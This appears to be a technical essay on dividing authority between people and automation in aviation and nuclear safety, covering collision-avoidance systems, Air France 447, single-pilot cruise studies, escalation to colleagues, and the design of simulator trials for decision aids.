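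Most of the failures to comply were slow or weak responses, which reduce the advisory's protection but don't send the aircraft the wrong way. The radar data were recorded every four seconds, so individual cases near the threshold are uncertain. Only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of encounters, so the danger of two crews choosing the same direction exists only in a minority of them. The study did not look at why pilots failed to comply.

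One way to help crews follow advisories is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, an option Airbus offers. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found in a simulator study that automatic flying increased the number of fully correct responses, but greatly reduced average compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may find that manoeuvre alarming and interfere, in which case automation would not remove the disagreement.

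### Pulling up at the last moment

Some fighters take control without the pilot's approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it starts a recovery "at the last instant". It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, and the pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

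The system acts so late because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. If it stepped in five seconds earlier, it would interrupt them constantly, and they would have reason to turn it off. Air Combat Command's design requirements include activating only when necessary to prevent a collision. By that point a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already, so it hardly matters what the pilot knows that the system doesn't. The system also avoids having to interpret body signals, because it works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

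Fighter Sweep quotes a timeline of a flight in which an automatic system saved a student who had lost control at about 17,000 feet. His instructor called "2 recover!" as the aircraft passed 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. Less than two seconds after that, during a third call, the system pulled the aircraft up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The instructor had diagnosed the problem correctly but could only call to the student.

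AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of the flights into terrain that cause three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. The 98% figure is a developer's estimate, and a count of saves leaves out unnecessary recoveries, but most individual saves are hard to dispute because the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

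### Shutting down a reactor

A nuclear reactor's protection system measures each important quantity through several separate channels and typically shuts the reactor down when at least two agree that it has crossed a limit. A single faulty sensor can then neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, acted on one sensor. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the protection system or a power failure cuts the current, the rods drop into the core within seconds.

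Either the operators or the automatic protection system can shut down a nuclear reactor, and neither can block a shutdown the other has started. Once the control rods begin to move in, operators can't reverse them partway, even if they think the alarm is false. Shutting down for a false alarm loses electricity sales and puts some strain on the plant, while failing to act on a real one could destroy the core.

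A manual shutdown switch is still worth having because automatic shutdown can fail. On 25 February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have cut the current at the Salem 1 plant in New Jersey failed to open after an automatic shutdown signal. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC. The same failure had occurred three days earlier, but no one noticed because an operator happened to press the manual switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

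Giving the machine this authority works only if shutting down is safe. At Chernobyl in 1986, inserting the control rods increased the power briefly because of a flaw in their design. Even a normal shutdown leaves the fuel producing several per cent of its former heat, so somebody still has to keep it cool. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown worked, and the emergency cooling also worked at first. But the operators could override the cooling, and they wrongly cut back the flow because they misread how much water the system held, even though they had several minutes to think.

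### An autoland that the crew left on

Garmin's Autoland can divert and land a small aircraft whose pilot has stopped responding. It first landed an aircraft in an actual emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers had a pressurisation problem. The aircraft landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated.

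The FAA first said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), and Autoland's radio messages announced an incapacitated pilot. But the operator's chief executive said in FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* that Autoland had come on by itself after the cabin pressure fell too far. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged, heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports. The operator called that decision a "conservative judgment" in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

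The loss of pressure was real, so this was not a false activation. But the message about the pilots was wrong, and controllers clearing the way had to act on it. Leaving the system on was also reasonable, because pilots who feel fine after losing cabin pressure may still be impaired.

The crew's account comes from the operator, which has an interest in showing that its pilots behaved well. One landing is too few to estimate how often Autoland would choose a bad airport or switch on without cause. Autoland's rule is easier to defend than one that gives a pilot five seconds to object, because a conscious pilot has most of a descent to press the disconnect button.

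### Air France 447: when the machine lets go

When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots have full authority whether or not they are ready. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its final report on the flight in 2012.

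At 02:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift.

The aircraft was still flying normally. The crew had to work out that the speed readings were false, that they had lost the stall protection, and that they should hold a standard pitch and thrust until the readings returned. They also had to fly by hand at high altitude, where the controls respond differently and they had not trained for this failure. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displayed no clear message about it.

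The pilot flying pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the procedure. The aircraft climbed steeply, and at 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

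The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid and the warning came back. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, also disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that they should raise it.

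The BEA found that the pilot's inputs destabilised the aircraft and that the crew never identified the stall. It linked those errors to surprise, weak coordination between the copilots, gaps in training and confusing displays. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the handover was survivable. That doesn't make it a good design, because some crews will handle a rare emergency badly.

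Disconnecting was a defensible response to bad data, since an autopilot that uses a false speed can cause a stall or an overspeed. The autopilot might instead have held the existing pitch and thrust for half a minute, while displaying a warning that the speeds were unreliable, to allow time for a diagnosis. This would need attitude data that did not depend on the failed probes, and engineers would have to test it against other failures that look similar.

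### Whether the last word must be human

The European Cockpit Association wants humans to remain the sole decision-making authority. Humans had that authority at Überlingen, where a commander chose to obey a controller's instruction instead of the machine's correct advice. Under the later rule, the pilot still flies the aircraft but no longer has most of the discretion that the commander used.

Supporters of human authority can point to sensor faults. In October 2008, false data about the angle at which the wing met the air led the flight computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his control at once, but at first this seemed to have no effect, and the computers' mistaken command briefly prevailed. On the 737 MAX, the pilots could stop the automation, but only if they recognised which system was acting.

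These accidents are good evidence for independent sensors and an override that works immediately, but weaker evidence for requiring human approval before the machine acts. Auto GCAS would be useless to an unconscious pilot if it waited for approval. With a cancel switch instead, it can still act when the pilot is unconscious, and a conscious pilot can stop a false activation.

A cancel switch isn't always an improvement, though. Operators who could cancel a reactor shutdown would have only seconds to judge whether it was needed, and they would prevent some necessary shutdowns as well as unnecessary ones. Following a false collision advisory usually changes an aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet, so a pilot who pauses to check an advisory risks far more than the check could save.

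Humans can be said to keep the last word because they wrote the rules that the machine applies, and they can revise rules such as ICAO's or a reactor's shutdown limits after an accident. A regulator can accept this without accepting that the pilot or operator must be able to refuse. Treating the rules as the human's last word also makes the rule-writers responsible for cases they didn't foresee, such as an aircraft that signals that nobody is able to fly it while its crew is awake.

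## Passing a decision to another person

Rules written in advance can't cover every case, so organisations also arrange for people to call on one another for help. The captain of Air France 447 came back to the cockpit quickly, but by then the aircraft had stalled and neither copilot could explain what was happening. Calling someone helps only if that person is fit to decide and learns what is going on while the decision can still affect the outcome.

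### The parts of an escalation pathway

An escalation pathway is a prearranged way to pass a decision or task to someone else. It needs a trigger, a recipient, the information to pass on, a rule for how much authority to transfer, and a fallback in case nobody answers in time.

| Part | Controller calls a supervisor | Nuclear crew calls for support | Lone pilot wakes a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
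| Trigger | Mostly the controller's or supervisor's judgement | Listed plant conditions, or the shift manager's judgement | A listed fault, or the pilot's judgement |
| Recipient | A supervisor in the same room | The shift manager and an on-shift engineer, then a support centre | One pilot, probably asleep |
| Information passed | Little, because the supervisor can see the traffic | Readings, the procedure in use, actions so far | Everything that changed during the rest |
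| Authority transferred | The supervisor decides on staffing; the controller keeps the aircraft | Others direct the emergency response; licensed operators keep the controls | Unclear while a sleeping captain is waking up |
| Fallback | Hold aircraft or refuse new ones | Stay in the procedure, with automatic protection running | Carry on alone with the autopilot |

The nuclear crew has the most help, but some of it is slow to arrive. Since Three Mile Island, US plants have kept an engineering adviser on shift. Specialists in the support centre may need about an hour to assemble after the plant declares a serious enough emergency. The crew can usually wait that long because the protection system has already responded in the first seconds. The centre takes over phone calls and analysis, but a licensed senior operator must approve any departure from the plant's licence that is needed to protect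 the public.

Backup ways of reaching another person are easy to neglect because the normal one nearly always works. Before the Überlingen collision, the normal one failed, and the Karlsruhe controller could not reach the controller in Zurich.

### Waking the other pilot

Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep while two fly. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a crew of two would take turns flying alone in cruise. Manufacturers brought the idea to EASA, which commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) summarises the results. Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes' recovery, but an eMCO rest would last two hours or more.

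#### A sick passenger and a closed airport

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine two-pilot crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each commander left the cockpit to "rest" in a briefing room or coffee bar while the other pilot flew alone.

In one scenario, the cabin crew reported after ten minutes that a passenger felt dizzy. Ten minutes later he was unconscious. He then seemed to recover, but 35 minutes into the flight a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Two pilots called their commander back after the first report and two after the second. The other five waited until the doctor's request.

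Niedermeier and Buch report that the early callers tended to have a lower workload because they could share the later decisions. The individual ratings support this only weakly. Three of the four early callers rated the mental demand of flying alone at 2 or 3 out of 10, but the fourth rated it 8.5, which raised their average to 3.9, the same as the other group's. The fourth pilot's crew had chosen a very close airport and had to descend steeply. Calling early gives a crew more time together but doesn't prevent a rushed plan.

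Three of the five late callers chose a diversion airport before their commander was back. One of them, with nobody there to catch the mistake, overlooked a notice that Lisbon had closed because of strong crosswinds and headed there. The crew found the mistake when they went through the options together, and changed to Faro, losing only a few minutes. In another crew, the commander also missed the notice and first chose Lisbon, even though he was back in his seat, so the error was not limited to pilots who were alone.

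#### An engine fire after a nap

Nobody really slept in that experiment, so it could not show how well a newly woken pilot performs. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) studied this in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, with five two-pilot crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots had arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep.

In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed a two-and-a-half-hour segment and had the same engine fire 40 minutes later.

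The crews with a newly woken pilot pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minute and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes. The other crews took 0.9 and 1.8 minutes. The crews with a woken pilot took longer to clear the fire warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, but Fischer and colleagues say that step is not urgent.

The experiment found no loss of speed in the urgent actions, but it is weak evidence that newly woken pilots are fit to fly. The researchers timed whole crews, and in one of the three crews the woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs. They had planned for ten crews and could not run statistical tests with five. They also measured speed, which suffers less than accuracy when people have just woken up.

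Crews who had to end the rest period early said it was hard to start working together again. After the airport closed, one captain deliberately worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up, and later wondered whether such adjustments could lead to unsafe decisions. Four of the five captains also reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

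### How long help takes

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Fischer and colleagues, citing EASA's *Duration of Sleep Inertia*, give its duration as 20 to 35 minutes. In a review, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon found evidence that it is worse after lost sleep or on waking from deep sleep, but they called any extrapolation to pilots' performance hypothetical.

In a hypothetical case, a lone pilot takes two minutes to notice that a problem needs a second person and one minute to call. A colleague who was asleep then takes three minutes to return and three to hear a briefing. Recovery from sleep adds 20 to 35 minutes to these nine, so full help arrives after 29 to 44 minutes. Walking back while recovering saves only three minutes, and a faster briefing also saves little, because most of the delay is recovery.

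A woken colleague recovers gradually, however, and pilots are poor judges of their own recovery. Zon and Roelen assume that sleep inertia fades exponentially. If 5% of the effect remained after 35 minutes, half would remain after about eight minutes and roughly 70% after four. The woken pilots in the simulator had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began. A pilot in that state could perhaps read out a checklist, but should not choose an airport.

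If the destination closes three hours before arrival, or a storm lies an hour ahead, the lone pilot has time to call a colleague and wait. After an engine failure, the pilot must deal with the engine and start descending alone, but may have help preparing the landing. In the sick-passenger scenario, the doctor asked for a landing 35 minutes into the flight, but a pilot who called at the first report would not have had a fully recovered colleague until 39 to 54 minutes into the flight.

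Other emergencies end or become unrecoverable long before that. The crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the sleeping pilot must wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask within that time. Zon and Roelen doubt that this is feasible. They assume that in a fire the flying pilot may put the colleague to work at once, even if the colleague is still groggy.

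If the flying pilot collapses while the other pilot is asleep, the aircraft would have to detect the collapse, wake the other pilot and fly itself until that pilot was alert enough to take over. A more common reason for a handover is a toilet break. Healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between toilet visits, and the planned segments last up to two and a half hours.

### The verdict on eMCO

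Zon and Roelen conclude that a level of safety equivalent to today's two-pilot operations "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main reasons are sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and the lack of equipment that detects incapacitation as well as a colleague does. The simulator experiments were far too small to estimate accident rates, and the conclusion doesn't prove that eMCO would cause more accidents, but those proposing to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works.

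The manufacturers argue that better aircraft systems, new procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot. They can fairly object that the study did not test their designs. According to Ferraiuolo's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025), Airbus, Dassault and Embraer all joined the project's consultation group. However, the manufacturers did not supply details of the systems meant to support briefings or detect incapacitation, so Zon and Roelen could not give them credit for those systems.

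Pilots' unions were in the same group and oppose the idea outright. The European Cockpit Association has campaigned against it under the slogan "One Means None". Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but accident data support the unions on the value of a second pilot who is awake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US data from 1980 to 1989. In scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In charter and similar flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. The comparison can't give a rate for eMCO, because those single-pilot aircraft were smaller and less automated, and eMCO would at least have a second pilot on board.

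### The collision near Reagan National

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was landing at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB's final report, in 2026, listed the FAA's failings first among the causes. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision, and had relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another.

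The NTSB also criticised how the tower was working that night, with one controller handling both the helicopters and the aircraft using the runways. These were normally separate jobs until later in the evening, but the tower had combined them about five hours before the collision. The supervisor on duty could have separated them again.

The controller told investigators that he began to feel a little overwhelmed 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, but that the traffic seemed manageable once one or two helicopters had left. Traffic then rose to 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision. The NTSB found that the workload of the combined jobs had degraded the tower team's performance, and that the tower had no process for assessing such risks as they developed. Someone in the room could have taken over the decision, but there was no firm trigger for passing it on.

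In another handover that night, the controller passed a decision to the helicopter crew, and this time the weakness was in the information they received. About two minutes before the collision, he told them about the jet and said it was circling to a different runway, but the word "circling" can't be heard on the helicopter's own voice recording. The crew said they had the jet in sight, and he approved their request to stay clear of it by eye, which made them responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. They may have been watching another aircraft.

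Twenty seconds before the collision, with a conflict alert sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but a brief press of the helicopter's microphone switch may have blocked the key words. The helicopter crew again said they had the traffic in sight. The controller did not warn the jet's crew about the helicopter, and the NTSB counted the lack of safety alerts to both crews among the causes. The jet's collision-avoidance system called out "traffic", but such systems do not give climb or descent instructions so close to the ground.

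A supervisor could have done little in those 20 seconds, because a second controller needs a briefing before taking over half the traffic. Separating the jobs would have been useful when the first controller began to feel overwhelmed, or earlier.

### Why people call late

People judge their workload by how it feels now, so a lull can make help seem unnecessary just before the next peak. Asking for help also takes effort before it saves any. Briefing a colleague might take two minutes and save six over the next fifteen, but a controller with two aircraft converging will put it off, and will have the same reason to put it off two minutes later.

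People may be reluctant to call a colleague even when they recognise the problem. Some pilots in the A350 experiment said they hesitated because interrupting someone's rest could upset the plan for the remaining flight. The late callers thought experienced pilots would wait longest, with captains calling last of all. Experience may help these pilots handle the problem alone, but it could also lead them to call too late for anyone to catch a mistake. Moving about and contacting the cabin would have helped captains in the A320 experiment stay awake, but they did both less often for fear of waking their colleague.

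Unclear thresholds add to the delay. Following an instruction such as "Call if the workload becomes too high" means assessing one's own capacity when there is the least to spare.

### Fixed triggers and discretion

In the A350 experiment's second scenario, a hydraulic system overheated and set off a type of warning that the crew's checklist gave as a reason to end the rest period. All nine pilots called their commander within four minutes. With the sick passenger, the checklist left the decision to the pilots, and they took between two and a half and 28 minutes from the first report to call. A hydraulic fault is also more obviously the commander's business than a dizzy passenger, so the checklist can't account for all of the difference.

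People don't always obey a fixed rule, either. The captains in the A320 experiment knew that the closed airport was on the list of reasons to end the rest, but they still hesitated. In the A350 experiment, returning commanders were supposed to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes, but in 11 of the 18 flights they helped to choose an airport or entered data. Few commanders would stay out of decisions during a double hydraulic failure on an aircraft for which they were responsible, particularly if they had spent the break in a coffee bar rather than in bed.

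Fixed triggers also produce unnecessary calls. If one dizzy passenger in ten led to a diversion, a rule to wake the colleague at every first report would interrupt nine rests unnecessarily for each useful call, and the colleague would be more tired for the landing. A rule to call when a passenger loses consciousness would have been a better compromise. With that rule, the five who called late would have had their commanders back about 15 minutes sooner.

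Nuclear plants combine fixed triggers with human judgement. US operators have lists of plant conditions that define each class of emergency, and must be able to declare one within 15 minutes of the instruments showing that a condition has been met. The person in charge can also declare an emergency on judgement alone. Cockpits and control towers should copy this arrangement, letting people use their judgement to act sooner than the trigger requires but not later. In a tower, the trigger could be a set number of aircraft, at which the supervisor would have to split combined jobs or record a reason for not doing so.

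### When the aid should make the call

An aid should call for help if the person in charge does not respond to it, or if waiting any longer would make help useless. The latest useful time to call is the time available minus the time a helper needs to become useful. Suppose a slow fuel leak gives a lone pilot 70 minutes to choose between two airports. If a colleague may need 44 minutes to become fully useful, the pilot has to call within 26 minutes. The aid should remind the pilot before then and make the call itself at 26 minutes unless the pilot has deliberately declined help.

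If the subtraction gives a negative number, the aid should still wake the colleague, who may be able to do simple tasks. But the airline cannot rely on that person's judgement, so it needs an aircraft that one pilot can handle for the whole emergency.

Wherever it can, the aid should use facts about the task, such as fuel, aircraft counts or an unanswered warning, to decide when to call another person, because monitoring the operator's body would give too many false alarms. It should also call someone who can still act. Before the collision near Reagan National, the conflict alert sounded for a controller who was already overloaded. The NTSB has recommended equipment that picks up other aircraft's position broadcasts and alerts pilots directly. It estimated that this equipment could have warned the jet's crew nearly a minute before the collision.

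When an aid calls another person to take over a decision, the person at the controls should keep authority until the recipient says "I have it" or the aid has established that nobody at the controls is responding. The aid should show the recipient what has changed, what the person at the controls has already tried and how much time is left. If the recipient does not acknowledge the call within a set time, the aid should move on to the fallback instead of calling the same person again.

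## How to test a decision aid under time pressure

Designers need to test the person, the aid and the deadline together, because some failures only show up when people use the aid. For example, a rule that has an aid wake a colleague after 26 minutes can be based on correct arithmetic and still fail because the lone pilot dismisses the reminder or the second pilot sleeps through the call. Designers also need to compare the results with those of similar people who face the same deadline without the aid. If the aid could act by itself, it is worth testing alone as well, to see whether the person improves the result.

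### Why the aid's accuracy is not enough

An aid for chemical-plant operators might look for the cause of a rising reactor temperature and recommend a response. If its developer reports that it is right 95% of the time, that figure doesn't measure how well operators perform with it. They may still reject its good advice, act on it too late, or follow bad advice when they would have done better alone.

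Wang and Baiocchi (2026) make the same point about medical software in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They add that people's behaviour changes as they get used to an aid, and that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with this change.

In an invented example, operators handle 80% of urgent faults successfully without an aid. They handle 92% when they first have one, but after three months they check it less and handle 86%. The immediate effect, which is all a one-day trial would measure, is a gain of 12 percentage points. The habituation effect is a loss of six, so the overall effect is a gain of six. If the aid is then switched off and these operators handle only 74%, they have also become six points worse than colleagues who never had it.

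To measure all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the aid throughout, giving others no aid, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. With five sessions there are ten possible schedules, so the trial needs at least ten people. A common and cheaper method is to switch the aid on and off at random from one case to the next. This gives a biased estimate if behaviour depends on past use, because nobody in the trial gets as used to the aid as someone who always has it.

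In their model, an aid affects the outcome only by changing which decision the person makes. In a control room, an aid can also change how soon the operator decides. Testers can allow for this by counting a decision as correct only if the operator acts on it before the deadline.

### Testing the machine by itself

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two experimental programs on exercises from the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, the main British air traffic service. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths. Instructors graded each program as it controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises.

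Neither program let aircraft get too close together, but both failed on safety. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even without further instructions, so that a slow pilot or a change in the wind doesn't create a conflict. By August 2025, after revisions, Hawk had passed in controlling, planning and coordination, but it failed on safety again because the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

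A tester who counted only losses of separation would have given both programs a perfect score. People can get lucky too, for example when a controller accepts a bad turn and the other aircraft happens to climb out of the way. Expert graders can catch this, but they don't always agree. When at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs by trainees and programs, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A trial should therefore use several graders, who preferably don't know which operators had the aid.

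The tests used only three exercises, and the August test appears to have reused them after the developers had read detailed comments on Hawk's first attempt. The tests also left out human factors and the skill of talking to pilots. They are a good check of whether a program can do the basic job, but not of how a controller would work with it.

### Building a simulator trial

#### Setting the deadline from the process

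The test deadline should match how long operators would have to act in the real plant. Suppose that an alarm sounds when the reactor reaches 180°C, that the temperature must stay below 200°C, and that extra cooling takes four minutes to stop the rise. If the temperature climbs by 2°C a minute, it will reach the limit in ten minutes, so the operator must act within six. The operator would have 16 minutes if it climbed by 1°C a minute, and four if it climbed by 2.5°C a minute.

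The trial could use these last two cases as its ample and tight deadlines. Testers should set both deadlines before they see how fast the participants are. Otherwise, a developer could shorten the deadline until unaided operators often fail, which would make a mediocre aid look good. The simulation should continue after the deadline so testers can see whether an operator was ten seconds late or had no idea what was wrong. Operators should see a countdown only if the real control room has one.

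The simulator also needs checking. Before relying on theirs, Carvell and colleagues replayed trainees' instructions in it and compared the flight paths with those from the college's simulators. They looked individually at any aircraft whose position differed by more than 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, in case the difference had created or removed a conflict.

#### Varying the advice and the time

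The core of the trial has four versions of the aid.

| Aid | What the operator gets | What a comparison with unaided operators shows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Ordinary instruments and alarms | The baseline |
| Right | The correct cause and response | How much good advice helps, after allowing for the time it takes to read |
| Wrong | A plausible but wrong cause and response | Commission errors, and whether operators recover from them |
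| Silent | An aid that appears to be working but reports nothing | Omission errors |

Running each version with both an ample and a tight deadline gives eight conditions. The tight deadline is essential because wrong advice may do much more harm when operators have no time to check it. For example, unaided operators might succeed 92% of the time with the ample deadline and 80% with the tight one, while operators given wrong advice succeed 70% and 20% of the time. Wrong advice would then lower the success rate by 22 percentage points with the ample deadline and by 60 with the tight one, and a trial with ample time alone would miss the larger drop.

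The wrong advice should resemble mistakes the aid could really make, such as those caused by a stuck sensor or old data. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The wrong ones came in borderline cases, where a real system would be more likely to make a mistake. But people find such cases harder too, so testers need to give the same cases to people without the aid.

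#### Keeping failures unexpected

An operator who has already caught two bad recommendations will examine the next one closely. A trial in which a quarter of the advice is wrong therefore provides plenty of data, but about people who have learned to be suspicious. A more realistic trial would give each operator a long run of good advice and then one bad recommendation, at a time that varies between operators. Testers should analyse any later failures separately. The response to the first bad recommendation is the most valuable result, and each operator can provide only one, so 30 such results require 30 operators.

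Operators may also guess what the trial is about, so testers can include unrelated faults and uneventful periods, and ask participants not to discuss the session with colleagues. In the medical experiment, the researchers told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often, which was honest and revealed little about the trial's purpose.

Unfamiliarity can also distort the results. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guidance on human factors in nuclear plants, says participants should train until their performance stops changing noticeably between trials, but not on the test scenarios. It also calls for a pilot study, with different participants, to find problems in the test itself.

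#### Adding worse conditions

Once the eight core conditions work, testers can make the evidence ambiguous, for example by having two temperature sensors disagree. They can also run sessions at the end of a night shift, or follow a quiet hour with a burst of alarms. The NRC's list of difficult situations includes fatigue and sudden changes in workload.

Escalation needs testing too, for example with a scenario in which the operator calls the shift supervisor, who is busy for three minutes or doesn't answer. Someone has to play the supervisor from a script so that all participants get equally useful help. Testers can then see whether the operator waits, calls someone else or takes a safe holding action.

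Testing every combination of conditions would take too many runs. There would be 96 combinations, or 960 runs at ten runs each, to cover four versions of the aid, two deadlines, clear or ambiguous evidence, a fresh or tired operator, and help that comes promptly, late or never. A trial should instead cover the core conditions thoroughly, then add each difficulty separately to the tight deadline, with both right and wrong advice. It should also include a few runs that combine several difficulties, because an operator who can cope with either fatigue or an absent supervisor may not cope with both at once.

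### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because an aid can improve one result and worsen another.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action before the deadline | Whether the operator prevented the harm | Lucky successes |
| The slowest response times | How close slower operators come to being late | Quick mistakes |
| Omission and commission errors | Whether operators missed what the aid missed, or followed it when it was wrong | Whether they would have made the same error unaided |
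| Questions about the state of the plant | Situation awareness | Whether the operator acts on that knowledge |
| Workload ratings | How demanding the task felt | Operators who find it easy because they have stopped checking |
| Recovery after wrong advice | Whether and how soon operators correct their course | Harm done before they recover |
| Calls for help | Whether operators call needlessly, late or not at all | Whether the helper can do anything useful |

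Small groups can miss the slowest operators, who are the most likely to respond too late. A random group of 20 operators has a 36% chance of including nobody from the slowest 5%. Testers also shouldn't drop runs in which the operator never responded. If six of ten operators recover from wrong advice in an average of 40 seconds and the other four never recover, reporting "an average recovery time of 40 seconds" would be misleading.

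Situation awareness is hard to measure under time pressure because freezing the simulation to ask questions gives the operator time to think, and a question about a particular valve may prompt them to look at it. Testers can instead ask questions at the end of the run, or during separate runs that don't count towards the success rate.

Testers can work out beforehand when a call for help would come too late, but they should judge whether a call was needless by what the operator knew at the time. If two sensors disagree about a dangerous temperature, calling the supervisor is reasonable even if the lower reading later proves correct. Besides "accepted" and "rejected", the score sheet needs options for changing a recommendation and for checking it with someone else, because either could be the best response or a waste of scarce time.

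### Errors that cluster in hard cases

Under the tight deadline, operators in the invented trial succeed 80% of the time without the aid, 96% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the success rate with the aid is

96% × (1 − w) + 20% × w.

| Wrong advice | Success after right advice | Success after wrong advice | Total with aid | Without aid |
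|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of events | 91.2% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 80% |
| 20% of events | 76.8% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 80% |

The aid helps a lot when 5% of its advice is wrong but hardly helps when 20% is wrong. It makes things worse when more than about 21% is wrong.

A decision aid can have a low error rate overall but a much higher one in hard cases. Out of 1,000 urgent events, an aid might give wrong advice in 30 of the 900 routine ones and 20 of the 100 hard ones. It would then be wrong in 5% of all events but 20% of the hard ones. A developer could truthfully advertise the 5% rate, even though operators need the aid most in the hard events.

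The table assumes that unaided operators succeed equally often in hard and routine cases, which a trial would have to check. If they succeed in only 65% of the hard cases, the aid is well worth having there. But the aid might be wrong because of a fault that a person would easily notice, such as a sensor stuck at one reading. Unaided operators might then succeed 95% of the time, and the aid would lower their success rate by about 14 points.

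Failures also differ in severity. Opening the wrong valve, for example, may be worse than doing nothing. If 20% of the aid's advice is wrong, 1,000 urgent events would produce 192 failures with the aid, 160 of them after wrong advice, and 200 without it. If a failure after wrong advice does twice as much harm as any other, those 192 failures do as much harm as 352 ordinary ones. The aid then does more harm than good once more than about 10% of its advice is wrong, whereas the threshold would be about 21% if all failures were equally harmful.

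The aid can also be tested alone. If the plant could carry out the aid's advice automatically and always in time, the aid would succeed in 95% of all events and 80% of the hard ones. With the operator in charge, the rates are 92.2% and 80.8%, so the operator slightly improves the result in hard cases but worsens it overall. That would be a reason to improve how the two work together, but not to remove the operator, who may also have to deal with events that the trial's designers didn't anticipate.

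### What 30 good runs can show

Suppose 30 operators each get right advice under the tight deadline and all of them succeed. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The calculation is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If operators failed in 9.5% of runs, about one in 20 tests of 30 runs would still have no failures. One failure in the 30 runs would raise the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

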